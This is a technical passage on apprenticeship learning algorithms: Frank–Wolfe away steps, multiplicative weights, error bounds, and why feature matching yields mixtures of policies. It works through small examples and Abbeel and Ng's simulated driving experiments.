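Let q be the distance from µ̂_E to the achievable set. Until this proof appears, every round satisfies the lemma, so the distance to µ̂_E after n rounds is at most R/√(n + 1). That distance can never be less than q, so the proof must appear within about R²/q² rounds. *Improving the distance reduction step in the von Neumann algorithm* (2014) credits Epelman and Freund with a bound of the same form for von Neumann's algorithm. The bound grows as q shrinks, but an estimate closer to the set also does less harm.

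These are also the only rounds in which the step size can exceed 1. The learner must then cut it to 1, which moves the average to µ(π) and discards all earlier policies. With an exact planner, the step size is never negative, because the best response always earns at least as much reward as the current mixture.

With this limit in place, the average approaches p, the achievable point nearest to µ̂_E. The Frank–Wolfe theorem still applies, because it only requires h to be smooth and convex. The squared distance from the average to p is therefore at most about 4R²/t after t rounds.

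Stopping is harder, because the distance to µ̂_E never reaches zero and the learner doesn't know q. The duality gap g solves this. Since p is the nearest achievable point to µ̂_E, the lines from p to µ̂_E and to µ̄ meet at a right angle or more, which implies

w·(p − µ̄) ≥ ‖p − µ̄‖².

The best response earns at least as much as p under w, so g ≥ ‖p − µ̄‖². A learner that stops once g ≤ ε² is therefore within ε of p, and it can compute g from quantities it already has. By the bound on g in *Conditional Gradient Methods*, it stops within about 4R²/ε² rounds, or 4,000 in the ten-feature setting. Because p is at least as close to µ_E as µ̂_E is, the learner's final distance from the expert is at most ε plus the error in µ̂_E.

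The algorithm can even converge faster when the target is slightly outside the achievable set. Suppose the target in the triangle were (5, 5), which demonstrations could not produce in that deterministic example. The nearest achievable point is still (4.5, 4.5), and the average gets within 0.1 of it after about 200 updates, compared with about 1,010 when the target is (4.5, 4.5) itself. Because the target is now beyond the side of the triangle, each projection moves the average further along its line, and C's probability falls faster.

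### The convergence experiment of 2004

In Abbeel and Ng's comparison on the 128 by 128 grids, where the projection algorithm did slightly better, both algorithms ran for 30 rounds with 64 features and an optimal expert. The plot shows distances multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts every feature total between 0 and 1. Both curves end below 0.04. At γ = 0.99, this means a loss of less than 4 in value, compared with an expert's total of at most about 30 on a typical grid.

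On the plot's scale, the general guarantee after 30 rounds is a distance of at most 8/√31 = 1.44. Exactly one feature is on at any time in this grid, so no two policies can be more than √2 = 1.41 apart, and the guarantee adds no information. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.04 takes 40,000 rounds. Using √2 instead of 8 as the largest distance lowers this to 1,250, still more than forty times as many as the experiment took. Part of the remaining difference is probably that real policies on this grid are much closer together than √2. The agent starts in a random cell and has to cross other blocks to reach a reward, so no policy can spend all its time in one block.

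*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* argues that the max-margin algorithm has a better theoretical convergence rate than the projection algorithm, and says the 2004 paper observed this empirically. The 2004 paper actually reports that the projection algorithm converged slightly faster. The theory concerns later rounds, when max-margin can drop a policy such as C at once and the projection algorithm cannot. Thirty rounds with 64 features may be too few for this to matter. In the example with 1,000 actions, the two algorithms produce the same mixtures until they have found every action, because neither has an unwanted policy to remove.

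## Faster variants and the effect of inexact steps

In the three-action example, the projection algorithm takes about 1,010 updates to get within 0.1 of µ_E, mostly because each update reduces policy C's weight in the mixture without removing it. In 1970, Philip Wolfe proposed a remedy for this kind of slowdown, which is to let the algorithm move directly away from a bad old policy as well as towards a new one. Zahavy and colleagues apply these "away steps" to apprenticeship learning.

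### Away steps

Each round begins as before, with weights w and a best response π. The predicted gain from moving towards π is w·(µ(π) − µ̄). The algorithm also finds the policy z in its current mixture with the lowest value under w, and computes the predicted gain from moving away from it, w·(µ̄ − µ(z)). It then moves in the direction with the larger predicted gain.

An away step of size s replaces µ̄ by µ̄ + s(µ̄ − µ(z)). This multiplies every probability in the mixture by 1 + s and then subtracts s from z's. If z has probability λ, s can be at most λ/(1−λ), and at that value z drops out of the mixture. Within that limit, the algorithm picks the s that brings µ̄ closest to µ_E.

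In the three-action example, the first two updates are the same as before and give the average (2.7, 3.6), with probabilities of 0.3 for C, 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. The weights are now (1.8, 0.9), under which the mixture earns 8.1, A earns 16.2 and C earns 0, so moving towards A and moving away from C both gain 8.1. Zahavy and colleagues' version takes the away step in a tie. With s = 0.4, C's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.02 and the distance to µ_E falls from 2.01 to 0.90. An ordinary step towards A then reduces the distance to 0.11, and a second step away from C, the fifth update in total, reduces it to 0.002. After five updates, the projection algorithm is still 1.33 away.

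Every round still needs one call to the planner, because the algorithm needs the best response in order to compare the two directions. It also has to store the probability and feature expectations of each policy in the mixture. By Carathéodory's theorem, k + 1 policies are always enough, and Zahavy and colleagues cite a procedure that keeps the mixture to that size.

### The linear rate and the facial distance

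With h equal to half the squared distance to µ_E, Zahavy and colleagues show that after t rounds

h ≤ (starting value of h) · exp(−ρt), with ρ = (1−γ)²C_f²/(8k).

The distance itself shrinks like exp(−ρt/2). Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence: each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of rounds.

C_f is the facial distance of the achievable set. Each face of the polytope, whether a corner, an edge or something larger, has a distance to the convex hull of the corners not on it, and C_f is the smallest of these distances. In the triangle, corner C is 6.36 from the opposite side, and A and B are each 9 from theirs, so C_f = 6.36 and ρ = 0.025. The theorem then guarantees a distance of 0.01 within about 510 rounds. The run above took five rounds, and the projection algorithm takes about 101,000.

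Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved this rate for any strongly convex function on a polytope. The difficulty in the proof is that an away step may hit its limit almost immediately and make hardly any progress. Each such step removes a policy that entered the mixture in an earlier round, so at most half of all steps can be of this kind, which halves the guaranteed rate.

C_f depends only on the shape of the achievable set, not on where µ_E lies in it. Nobody has bounded it in terms of k, γ or the number of states, and Zahavy and colleagues leave this as an open problem. C_f can be tiny, because it never exceeds the distance between the set's two closest corners, which may be almost zero.

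For example, suppose we add a fourth action to the triangle, leading to an absorbing state with features (0.501, 0.501). The new corner is (4.509, 4.509), only 0.013 beyond the side joining A and B. C_f drops to 0.013, and the number of rounds that guarantees a distance of 0.01 rises from 510 to about 128 million, compared with 2 million under the projection algorithm's ordinary bound, R²/ε². The linear rate is certain to be faster once ε is small enough, but a user cannot tell from the theorem whether it is faster at any accuracy that matters in practice.

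The error can fall to zero only if the target is achievable. For other targets, Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi bound how far h is above its minimum, so the average still converges to the nearest achievable point at the linear rate. Zahavy and colleagues' formula leaves out the minimum, so it is correct only for an achievable target.

They compared the two methods in two simulated tasks, averaging over ten runs of each. They ran 100 rounds in a 5 by 5 gridworld with a single rewarding cell, and 50 on a three-lane highway with one slower car to overtake and features for speed, collisions and off-road driving. Away steps got clearly closer to the expert's feature expectations in both tasks, though the paper shows the results only as plots.

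In both experiments, policies came from Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions by trial and error, rather than from an exact planner. Each policy's feature expectations were estimated from 300 simulated trajectories in the gridworld and 1,000 on the highway. Zahavy and colleagues found that the advantage of away steps grew as they spent more computation on Q-learning and simulation. That makes sense, since a faster rate can't help much once most of the remaining distance comes from planning and simulation error.

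### Equal weight for every round

A simpler way to get rid of C is to give every policy the same weight. Syed (2010) does this in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, with what he calls the Blackwell algorithm, after David Blackwell's theorem on repeated games with vector payoffs. In each round, w points from the average of all the feature expectation vectors found so far to µ_E. After T rounds, the average is within R/√T of µ_E, where R = √k/(1−γ) as before.

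The direct argument for the projection algorithm gives this same bound, so the factor of log k that Syed presents as an improvement on that algorithm comes from the analysis. His method does avoid Abbeel and Ng's final quadratic program. In the three-action example, C's probability is 1/T after T policies and the distance is at most 9/T, so 90 policies are enough to bring the distance down to 0.1.

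### Multiplicative weights

The bounds so far all grow in proportion to k. Syed and Schapire replace k by its logarithm, by treating the problem as a game between two players. One player picks reward weights w and the other picks a mixed policy ψ. The payoff to the policy player is

w·µ(ψ) − w·µ_E,

the amount by which the apprentice beats the expert, and the reward player tries to make it as small as possible. As before, their weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and features may range from −1 to 1.

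Written as a table, the game has k rows, one per feature, and a column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many for the usual linear program. Syed and Schapire therefore use the multiplicative-weights algorithm of Freund and Schapire, which needs only a planner and the feature expectations of the policies that the planner returns:

1. Give every feature the weight 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get w, and compute a best response π.
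3. For each feature i, compute xᵢ = ((1−γ)(µᵢ(π) − µ̂ᵢ) + 2)/4, where µ̂ᵢ is the i-th entry of µ̂_E. This always lies between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the weight of feature i by β to the power xᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)), and go back to step 2.

Since β is less than 1, a feature's weight shrinks most when the latest policy collects much more of that feature than the expert does. The next reward therefore puts relatively more weight on the features the apprentice has collected least of compared with the expert. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that uses each round's policy with probability 1/T. The user has to choose T in advance because β depends on it.

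In the three-action example, w starts at (½, ½), and A and B tie. If the planner returns A, the weights for T = 100 become about 0.494 and 0.506, which makes B the best response. After the planner returns B, the weights are equal again. The planner alternates between A and B and never returns C, so after any even number of rounds the uniform mixture matches the expert exactly.

Syed and Schapire's theorem asks for

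T ≥ 9 ln k/(2(ε′(1−γ))²)

rounds, where ε′ is a third of the total error ε if there are no other errors. The other two thirds cover the error in µ̂_E, as in their bound on the number of demonstrations.

The logarithm does not make the method faster for every k. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the total error is 1, so the projection algorithm has to get within ½ of µ̂_E. Abbeel and Ng allow weights of either sign. To do the same, multiplicative weights needs a negated copy of every feature. It also needs one feature that is always zero so that the weights can sum to less than 1, which makes 2k + 1 features.

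| Method | k = 10 | k = 64 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection or Blackwell algorithm | 4,000 | 25,600 | 400,000 |
| Multiplicative weights, published formula | 12,300 | 19,700 | 30,800 |
| Multiplicative weights, without the division by 4 | 5,500 | 8,700 | 13,700 |

By the published formula, multiplicative weights needs fewer rounds only from 46 features upwards. With ten features it needs three times as many.

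The last row of the table is there because the proof of the formula, which Syed gives in full in his thesis, contains a mistake. Step 3 divides the difference between apprentice and expert by 4, but the proof never multiplies the resulting error back by 4. Restoring the factor makes the required T sixteen times larger. If the original features lie between 0 and 1, an easy fix is to leave out the division by 4 (and the constant 2, which has no effect on w). The standard analysis of multiplicative weights then gives about 2 ln(2k+1)/(ε′(1−γ))² rounds, fewer than the published formula.

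All these methods except away steps have a worst-case bound proportional to 1/ε². Zahavy and colleagues point out that multiplicative weights cannot improve on this in general, because it relies on a guarantee that holds against any sequence of opposing moves.

### When the apprentice can beat the expert

The guarantee for feature matching is two-sided, so the apprentice can't do much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire's guarantee has only one side:

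value of the apprentice ≥ value of the expert + v* − ε.

Here v* is the value of the game, the largest advantage over the expert that the apprentice can guarantee under every admissible reward. It is never negative, and it can be positive when the user knows the sign of every feature, for instance that speed is good and collisions are bad.

Suppose the expert in the three-action example always picks C, and both features are known to be good. The apprentice can mix A and B equally and collect 4.5 of each feature, while the expert collects none. It beats the expert by 4.5 under every admissible reward, so v* = 4.5. The projection algorithm would match the expert and also collect none.

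The risk is that the user gets the signs wrong. If the true weights are (−½, −½), the same mixture earns −4.5, while an exact copy of the expert earns 0. Syed advises including both a feature and its negation whenever the sign is in doubt, and proves that the best mixture then matches the expert exactly on that feature. If the mixture scored higher than the expert on the feature, it would score lower on the negated copy. A reward with all its weight on that copy would then make the apprentice worse than the expert, which is impossible because v* is never negative. The apprentice can still do better than the expert on the other features.

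Syed and Schapire tested this on a small driving simulator. Its three features were speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, each scored so that higher is better. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The other, the "bad" expert, drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
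|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Projection | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Multiplicative weights | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |

For the last row they set µ_E to zero, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. The figures are the same as with the bad expert. In that experiment, then, the good driving seems to have come from the signs of the features, not from the demonstrations.

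No policy can beat the fast expert on speed, so v* is 0 and the theorem allows the apprentice to crash as often as the expert did. The apprentice actually crashed less than half as often. Syed's thesis may explain why. He proves that, under some technical conditions, multiplicative weights finds a policy that first makes the smallest payoff as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Such a policy keeps improving on collisions even when it can't gain on speed.

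The choice of units also matters when the apprentice tries to beat the expert. If we halve the first feature in the example where the expert always picks C, policy A collects 4.5 of it, and the best mixture changes from equal shares of A and B to two thirds A and one third B. Units don't affect exact feature matching, because equal totals remain equal in any unit. Syed asks whether measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour would make the apprentice drive faster, and shows that in general such a change can alter the best mixture.

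### Errors from planning, simulation and the reward model

So far the planner has been exact, and so have the feature expectations of the apprentice's own policies. Syed and Schapire allow for four kinds of error:

- ε_P is the most by which each round's policy falls short of the best value for that round's reward.
- ε_F is the largest error in any estimated feature total of the apprentice's policies.
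- ε_H is the error from cutting demonstrations short.
- ε_R is the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the closest weighted sum of the features.

Their bounds on T and m continue to hold if

ε′ ≤ (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1−γ))/3.

Planning errors do not build up over the rounds because the final mixture is an average of the rounds. An error of 0.1 in each of 12,300 rounds adds 0.1 to the total error. The simulation error counts twice because the proof switches from true to estimated feature totals and back. Truncation also counts twice, because µ̂_E enters the comparison twice. The error in the reward model is multiplied by the same factor as in feature matching.

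With γ = 0.9, ε = 1, ε_P = 0.1, ε_F = ε_H = 0.05 and ε_R = 0.01, the four terms add up to 0.5. This lowers ε′ from ⅓ to ⅙, which quadruples both the rounds and the demonstrations. ε′ is most sensitive to the reward model's error, ε_R. If ε_R were 0.05, its term alone would equal ε, and no number of rounds would be enough.

Syed says that the same analysis covers the projection and Blackwell algorithms with minor changes. For the projection algorithm we can see the effect directly in the convergence proof, which relies on a ≥ d: measured from µ̄ in the direction of w, the best response is at least as far away as µ̂_E. Suppose that, because of errors, we only know that a ≥ d/2. The proof then gives

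1/(new distance)² ≥ 1/d² + 1/(4R²),

which is a quarter of the usual guaranteed increase. If w has length 1, planning and simulation errors can shorten a by at most ε_P plus the Euclidean error in µ(π). The algorithm therefore needs at most four times as many rounds until the distance falls to twice the sum of these two errors. Once the distance is smaller than the sum, the planner may return a policy that makes no progress at all.

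The condition that w has length 1 is important in practice. The projection algorithm as written uses w = µ̂_E − µ̄, which gets shorter as the average approaches its target, so the rewards shrink too. A planner with a fixed tolerance therefore becomes less accurate relative to the rewards in every round. If its tolerance on this shrinking reward is ε_RL, the requirement that a be at least d/2 becomes d² ≥ 2ε_RL. With a tolerance of 0.005, progress is guaranteed only down to a distance of 0.1. Rescaling w to length 1 before planning lowers this limit to 0.01.

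Ambainis and Lim analyse the shrinking version and reach a similar condition, ε ≥ √ε_RL. They claim that the algorithm stops within

O( k/((1−γ)²(ε² − ε_RL)) · log(k/((1−γ)²ε²)) )

rounds, which is Abbeel and Ng's bound with ε² reduced by the planner's tolerance. Their proof does not quite establish this, because it bounds the progress per round from above where it needs a bound from below. The argument with a ≥ d/2 gives a bound of the same kind, 4R²/ε² rounds, whenever ε² ≥ 2ε_RL.

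Their practical version also approximates the support vector machine step and estimates all feature expectations by simulation. Following an unpublished supplement from Abbeel and Ng, they allow for these errors by adding them to the distance from µ̂_E at which the algorithm can stop. However, this version's stopping test uses the distance from µ̂_E to each single policy, not to a mixture. In the three-action example, every policy is 6.36 from µ_E, so the algorithm would never stop if the estimates were exact.

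Their paper mainly aims to give a quantum algorithm, whose running time per round grows with √k and √|A| rather than with k and |A|. But its running time depends much more heavily on the accuracy ε and on 1−γ, with a factor of 1/((1−γ)¹⁶ε²⁴) compared with 1/((1−γ)⁷ε⁶) for the classical algorithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, on the 128 by 128 grid with four actions, the quantum algorithm's better dependence on problem size would make it about two times faster, while the higher power of 1/(1−γ) alone would make it a billion times slower at γ = 0.9.

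Zahavy and colleagues instead handle simulation error with stochastic Frank–Wolfe, which simulates more trajectories in later rounds. Round t uses (G(t+1)/(βD²))² trajectories, where G bounds the length of the gradient, β is the smoothness of h (here 1) and D is the diameter of the achievable set. The square on D is probably a misprint, because it makes the number of trajectories depend on the units of the features. If D² is replaced by D, and G is no larger than D, round t needs at most (t+1)² trajectories. The number of rounds has the same bound as for exact Frank–Wolfe.

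With the growing schedule, the bound for ten features, γ = 0.9 and a distance of ½ is about 16,000 rounds and 1.4 trillion simulated trajectories in total. Simulating the same number of trajectories for every policy gives a much lower bound on the total. We can split the ½ into ⅙ for simulation error and ⅓ for the algorithm, which then needs at most 36,000 rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, about 300,000 trajectories per policy, or about 11 billion in total, are enough for all the estimates to be this accurate with probability 95%. However, the user must fix the accuracy in advance, which the growing schedule doesn't require.

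## Why the result is a mixture and not one deterministic policy

All the algorithms above return a probability distribution over policies, but many users would prefer a single policy. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) notes that random behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore hard to debug, that it is unpopular in medicine, and that all units of a product should have the same design. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A mixed policy follows one of its component policies for the whole trip, but two cars from the same factory could still drive differently.

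The algorithm returns a mixture for three separate reasons. Deterministic policies reach only finitely many feature expectation vectors, the planner returns policies for only some of those vectors, and the learner has to do well under an unknown reward.

### Finitely many points

In the three-action example, A, B and C all lie 6.36 from the expert's vector, (4.5, 4.5), and each earns 4.5 less than the expert under some admissible reward. An equal mixture of A and B loses nothing relative to the expert under any reward.

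This expert chooses at random, but an expert with a firm preference can also have feature expectations between the corners. Suppose the expert always wants A but picks B by mistake one time in ten. Then µ_E = (8.1, 0.9), and the learner returns a mixture that also picks B one time in ten. If w = (1, 0), the mixture earns 8.1, while policy A alone would earn 9.

The demonstrations may also come from several people. If two of them always choose A and a third always chooses B, the pooled vector is (6, 3), although nobody behaved randomly. Feature matching earns 6 if w = (1, 0) and 3 if w = (0, 1), while a learner that follows the majority would earn 9 in the first case and 0 in the second. So the mixture gives the third person some reward, but all three get less than they would by acting for themselves.

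Sampling noise can have the same effect. Suppose action A fails one time in ten, leading to C's absorbing state, so that µ(A) = (8.1, 0), and the expert always chooses A. Ten demonstrations will include two or more failures with probability 26%. If there are exactly two, the estimate is (7.2, 0), and the projection algorithm matches it by mixing A with probability 8/9 and C with probability 1/9. The learner then sometimes chooses C, which the expert never did, only because A failed more often than expected in the demonstrations.

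### The planner returns only corners

For any reward, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, and Zahavy and colleagues point out that policy iteration, a standard planning method, always returns a deterministic one. The vector that converges to µ_E is an average of these policies' vectors, so the algorithm can return a mixture even when a single deterministic policy would be enough.

Suppose we add a fourth action to the example, leading to an absorbing state with features (0.49, 0.49). The policy D that takes it has the vector (4.41, 4.41), only 0.13 from µ_E. But D is never optimal unless w = 0. If w₁ + w₂ is positive, A or B has a higher value than D. If it is negative, C does. If it is zero, one of A and B has a positive value and D has a value of zero. The planner never returns D, so both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms mix only the other three policies. A user who could accept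 an error of 0.13 might well prefer D, but would have to find it another way.

### One policy for every reward

Mixing also protects the learner against its ignorance of w*. The following table shows how much each policy earns relative to the expert.

| True weights | A | B | C | A and B, half each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −4.5 | +4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |

Without C, this is matching pennies. One player picks a policy, and an opponent who knows that choice picks the reward. Whichever deterministic policy the first player picks, the opponent can make the first player lose 4.5 by putting all the weight on the other feature. If the first player instead picks each policy with probability one half, and the opponent knows only these probabilities, the opponent gains nothing.

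Syed and Schapire use this game to prove that a mixture at least as good as the expert always exists. Suppose first that the opponent has to move first and reveal w. The learner can then plan for that w, and the resulting deterministic policy earns at least as much as the expert. So

min over w of (max over policies of w·µ(π) − w·µ_E) ≥ 0.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of play doesn't matter in a zero-sum game when both players may randomise. The learner can therefore move first and still guarantee at least 0:

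max over mixtures of (min over w of w·µ(ψ) − w·µ_E) ≥ 0.

The swap fails if the learner must pick a deterministic policy. In the example, the first expression is 0 for deterministic policies, and the second is −4.5. A theorem from Syed, Bowling and Schapire's 2008 paper converts a mixture into a stochastic policy. Zahavy and colleagues cite it when they remark that solving the problem over deterministic or mixed policies makes no difference, but the remark is true of stochastic policies, not deterministic ones.

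They also describe the first problem, finding the worst-case w, as inverse reinforcement learning, and the second as apprenticeship learning. Solving the first does not solve the second. In the example, w = (½, ½) is a worst-case reward that makes the expert optimal, but A, B and every mixture of the two are also optimal for it. A planner given this w may therefore return A, which loses 4.5 if the true weights are (0, 1).

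The unknown reward forces the learner to mix only if its performance must be guaranteed for every w. Abbeel and Ng's theorem provides this guarantee without a prior over rewards. A user with a probability distribution over the possible weights could maximise the expected value instead of guarding against the worst w. Since value is linear in w, this is the same as planning for the average weight vector, and some deterministic policy is optimal for that. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely, the average is (½, ½), and policy A has the same expected value as the expert, 4.5, although it is equally likely to earn 4.5 less than the expert or 4.5 more.

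### Some policy for each reward, or one mixture for all of them

When the max-margin algorithm stops, it has a list of policies π₀, …, πₙ with the property that

for every admissible w, there is an i such that w·µ(πᵢ) ≥ w·µ_E − ε.

The mixture has a stronger property:

there are probabilities λ₀, …, λₙ such that, for every admissible w, w·(λ₀µ(π₀) + … + λₙµ(πₙ)) ≥ w·µ_E − ε.

In the first statement, the choice of policy may depend on w, while in the second, a single set of probabilities must work for all w. The second implies the first because, for any w, the best policy in a mixture does at least as well as the mixture's average. The first implies the second by the minimax theorem, but only because the second allows mixing.

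Syed and Schapire say of both their own algorithm and the projection algorithm that a user who wants a single stationary policy can have one, because the guarantee must hold for at least one policy in the mixture. This is correct for the true w*, because if the mixture earns at least the expert's value minus ε, so does at least one of its components. But which component does so depends on w*. In the example, A earns at least as much as the expert exactly when w₁ ≥ w₂, and B does exactly when w₂ ≥ w₁. The demonstrations show each action half the time, so the user can't tell from them which case holds.

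Picking one component at random and keeping it may not help much. Suppose there are ten actions, each leading to its own absorbing state, which has its own feature, and the expert uses all ten equally often. If only one feature carries a reward, with weight 1, the expert and the mixture both earn 0.9. One component earns 9 and the other nine earn nothing, so a user who picks at random has a nine in ten chance of earning less than the expert.

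The mixture also follows a single component in each episode, and its guarantee applies to the average over the draw, so it is important to draw again for each episode. In the three-action example with w = (1, 0), an agent that redraws for each of 1,000 episodes earns about 4,500 in total, with a standard deviation of about 142. An agent that draws once and keeps the policy earns either 9,000 or nothing. Both have the same expected total, but only the first is likely to come close to what the expert would earn.

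### Selection by inspection

Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person test the policies on the list and choose one that performs acceptably. By choosing, the person supplies information that the demonstrations lack. In the three-action example, the person only needs to know which of the two features matters more. This is often a reasonable request, because people who can't write down reward weights may still be able to say which of two drivers they prefer.

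Choosing a policy by inspection can also produce a better result than matching the expert. If w = (1, 0), the person would choose A, which earns 9, twice as much as the expert or the mixture. But a person who chooses wrongly can earn 4.5 less than the expert, which cannot happen with the mixture.

Abbeel and Ng selected policies by inspection in their driving experiment. The simulated car travels at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and the driver can steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. Sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a collision. Five features describe the car's position across the road, and ten describe the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, they selected one policy for each style.

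The table shows their figures for the demonstration and then for the selected policy. The last column is the Euclidean distance between the two over the six features they report.

| Style | Collisions | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.203 / 0.229 | 0.598 / 0.604 | 0.066 / 0.076 | 0.05 |
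| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.467 / 0.320 | 0.470 / 0.576 | 0 / 0 | 0.19 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.706 / 0.745 | 0.291 / 0.255 | 0.05 |
| Off road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.291 / 0.267 | 0.706 / 0.733 | 0.04 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.01 |

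For each style, a single policy reproduced the driving recognisably, and four of the five policies are close to the demonstration on these features. This is less surprising than in the three-action example, because traffic changes from moment to moment and a deterministic policy that reacts to it can spend part of the time in each lane.

The nasty style has the poorest match. The demonstrator divided the time almost equally between the middle and right lanes, but the selected policy spent nearly twice as long in the right lane as in the middle. Mixing it with a policy that spends more time in the middle lane could have reduced the difference. But the selected policy also hit cars 14% more often than the demonstrator, which is an improvement for this style, and exact matching would have removed that improvement.

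The experiment provides little evidence about the mixture itself, because Abbeel and Ng report no results for one. They also note that the experiment has no true reward, so they could not measure whether any selected policy earned as much as the demonstrator. The people who selected the policies presumably knew which style they were looking for. So the experiment shows that a person who knows the task can find a good policy on the list, but not that a learner without such help could.

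Inspection works less well for rare events. The nice policy has a collision figure of 0.0001, or one time step in 10,000, which at ten steps a second is about one step every 17 minutes. A person who watches for two minutes will most likely see no collision, even if the policy crashes several times as often.

### How many policies the mixture needs

After 30 rounds there are 31 policies on the list, counting the starting one. Abbeel and Ng note that Carathéodory's theorem reduces the number needed to at most k + 1, where k is the number of features. With 15 features, a person would have to inspect at most 16 policies.

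The proof of the theorem also gives a way to shorten the list. For any k + 2 vectors µ(π₁), µ(π₂), … in k dimensions, there are coefficients c₁, c₂, …, not all zero, that sum to zero and satisfy c₁µ(π₁) + c₂µ(π₂) + … = 0. Adding a multiple of these coefficients to the mixture's probabilities changes neither their sum nor the mixture's feature expectations. We can increase the multiple until some probability reaches zero, drop that policy, and repeat.

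For example, let D be a fourth policy with the vector (4.5, 4.5), and mix A, B, C and D with probability ¼ each. The mixture's feature expectations are (3.375, 3.375). D's vector is the average of A's and B's, so moving equal amounts of probability from A and B to D doesn't change the mixture's feature expectations. Moving all of A's and B's probability leaves ¾ on D and ¼ on C.

The limit of k + 1 policies is tight, since matching an expert at (3, 3) in the original triangle requires all three corners. A point on the boundary of the achievable set needs at most k policies, so two are enough for (4.5, 4.5). In the 128 by 128 grid, the 64 feature totals always add up to 1/(1−γ), so the achievable set has at most 63 dimensions and 64 policies are enough.

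A similar limit applies to policies that randomise separately in each state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with M constraints on expected totals, some optimal policy of this kind uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In the three-action example, maximising the first feature while keeping the second at 4.5 or more involves one constraint, and the solution uses two actions in the start state instead of one. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) describes a problem with just two states, deterministic transitions and one constraint, in which the only optimal stationary policy is random for all but two start distributions.

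If a small error is acceptable, the number of policies need not grow with the number of features. *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015) traces this result to Maurey's lemma in functional analysis. *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs* (2014) proves a version of it by sampling. If we draw n policies independently from the mixture and give each draw probability 1/n, the expected squared distance between the new mixture's feature expectations and the original's is V/n, where V is the average squared distance between a policy's feature expectations and the original mixture's. At least one possible sample of n policies has a squared distance no larger than this average, so V/ε² policies are enough for an error of ε.

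The bound does not contain k, but V may depend on it. If all k features can be on at once, V can be as large as k/(4(1−γ)²). For an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, the bound is then 25k policies, more than the k + 1 from Carathéodory's theorem. If only one feature can be on at a time, as in the grid, V is at most 1/(1−γ)², and 100 policies are enough for the same error, however many features there are.

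In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely actions, 75 policies were enough to get within 1 of µ_E. Getting within 0.5 takes 245, and getting within 0.1 takes 891.

Keeping the error in every feature total below ε is enough for a guarantee about value. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this takes slightly more than ln(2k)/(2(ε(1−γ))²) policies. When ε is a tenth of the largest total, that is 243 policies for 64 features and 381 for 1,000. This is fewer than k + 1 only when there are more than about 320 features.

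Combettes and Pokutta (2019), in *Revisiting the Approximate Carathéodory Problem via the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, obtain the same kind of bound without sampling. They run the Frank–Wolfe algorithm towards the target and count the corners it uses. For squared Euclidean distance, this is the projection algorithm, so the projection algorithm builds a short mixture if it is stopped early. They also report that a version that recomputes the best mixture of all the corners found so far, as the max-margin algorithm does, needs far fewer corners in practice.

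For the largest error in any one entry, they give a bound proportional to D²/ε², where D is the Euclidean diameter of the set, and call it dimension-free. That name can be misleading in apprenticeship learning, because D² can grow in proportion to k if all the features can be on at once. The older bound with ln k is then much smaller.

### When one deterministic policy is enough

If the expert is the only optimal policy for some reward, then µ_E is a corner, and a learner that knows µ_E exactly can match it with a deterministic policy. One policy can also be enough when the user knows that all the features are good. For example, if the expert always picks C, then A collects at least as much of both features, so A does at least as well as the expert under any non-negative weights. But guaranteeing an advantage of 4.5 over this expert under all such weights requires a mixture of A and B.

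Randomness in the environment can replace randomness in the policy. Suppose the start state in the three-action example has 100 equally likely versions that differ only in a number from 1 to 100. A deterministic policy that chooses A in versions 1 to 50 and B in the rest has the vector (4.5, 4.5), an exact match. For any other mixture of A and B, some deterministic policy matches both totals to within 0.045.

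Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove the limiting case of this in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*. They call a decision process atomless if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In a discounted atomless process with bounded rewards, for every policy and any finite number of features, there is a deterministic stationary policy with the same expected totals. Deterministic policies therefore reach every point in the achievable set.

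This theorem requires an atomless decision process. A simulator in which each action leads to one definite next state is not atomless, even if its state space is continuous. No finite decision process is atomless either, so the theorem does not cover the discretised highway on which Abbeel and Ng planned. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, without giving a way to find it.

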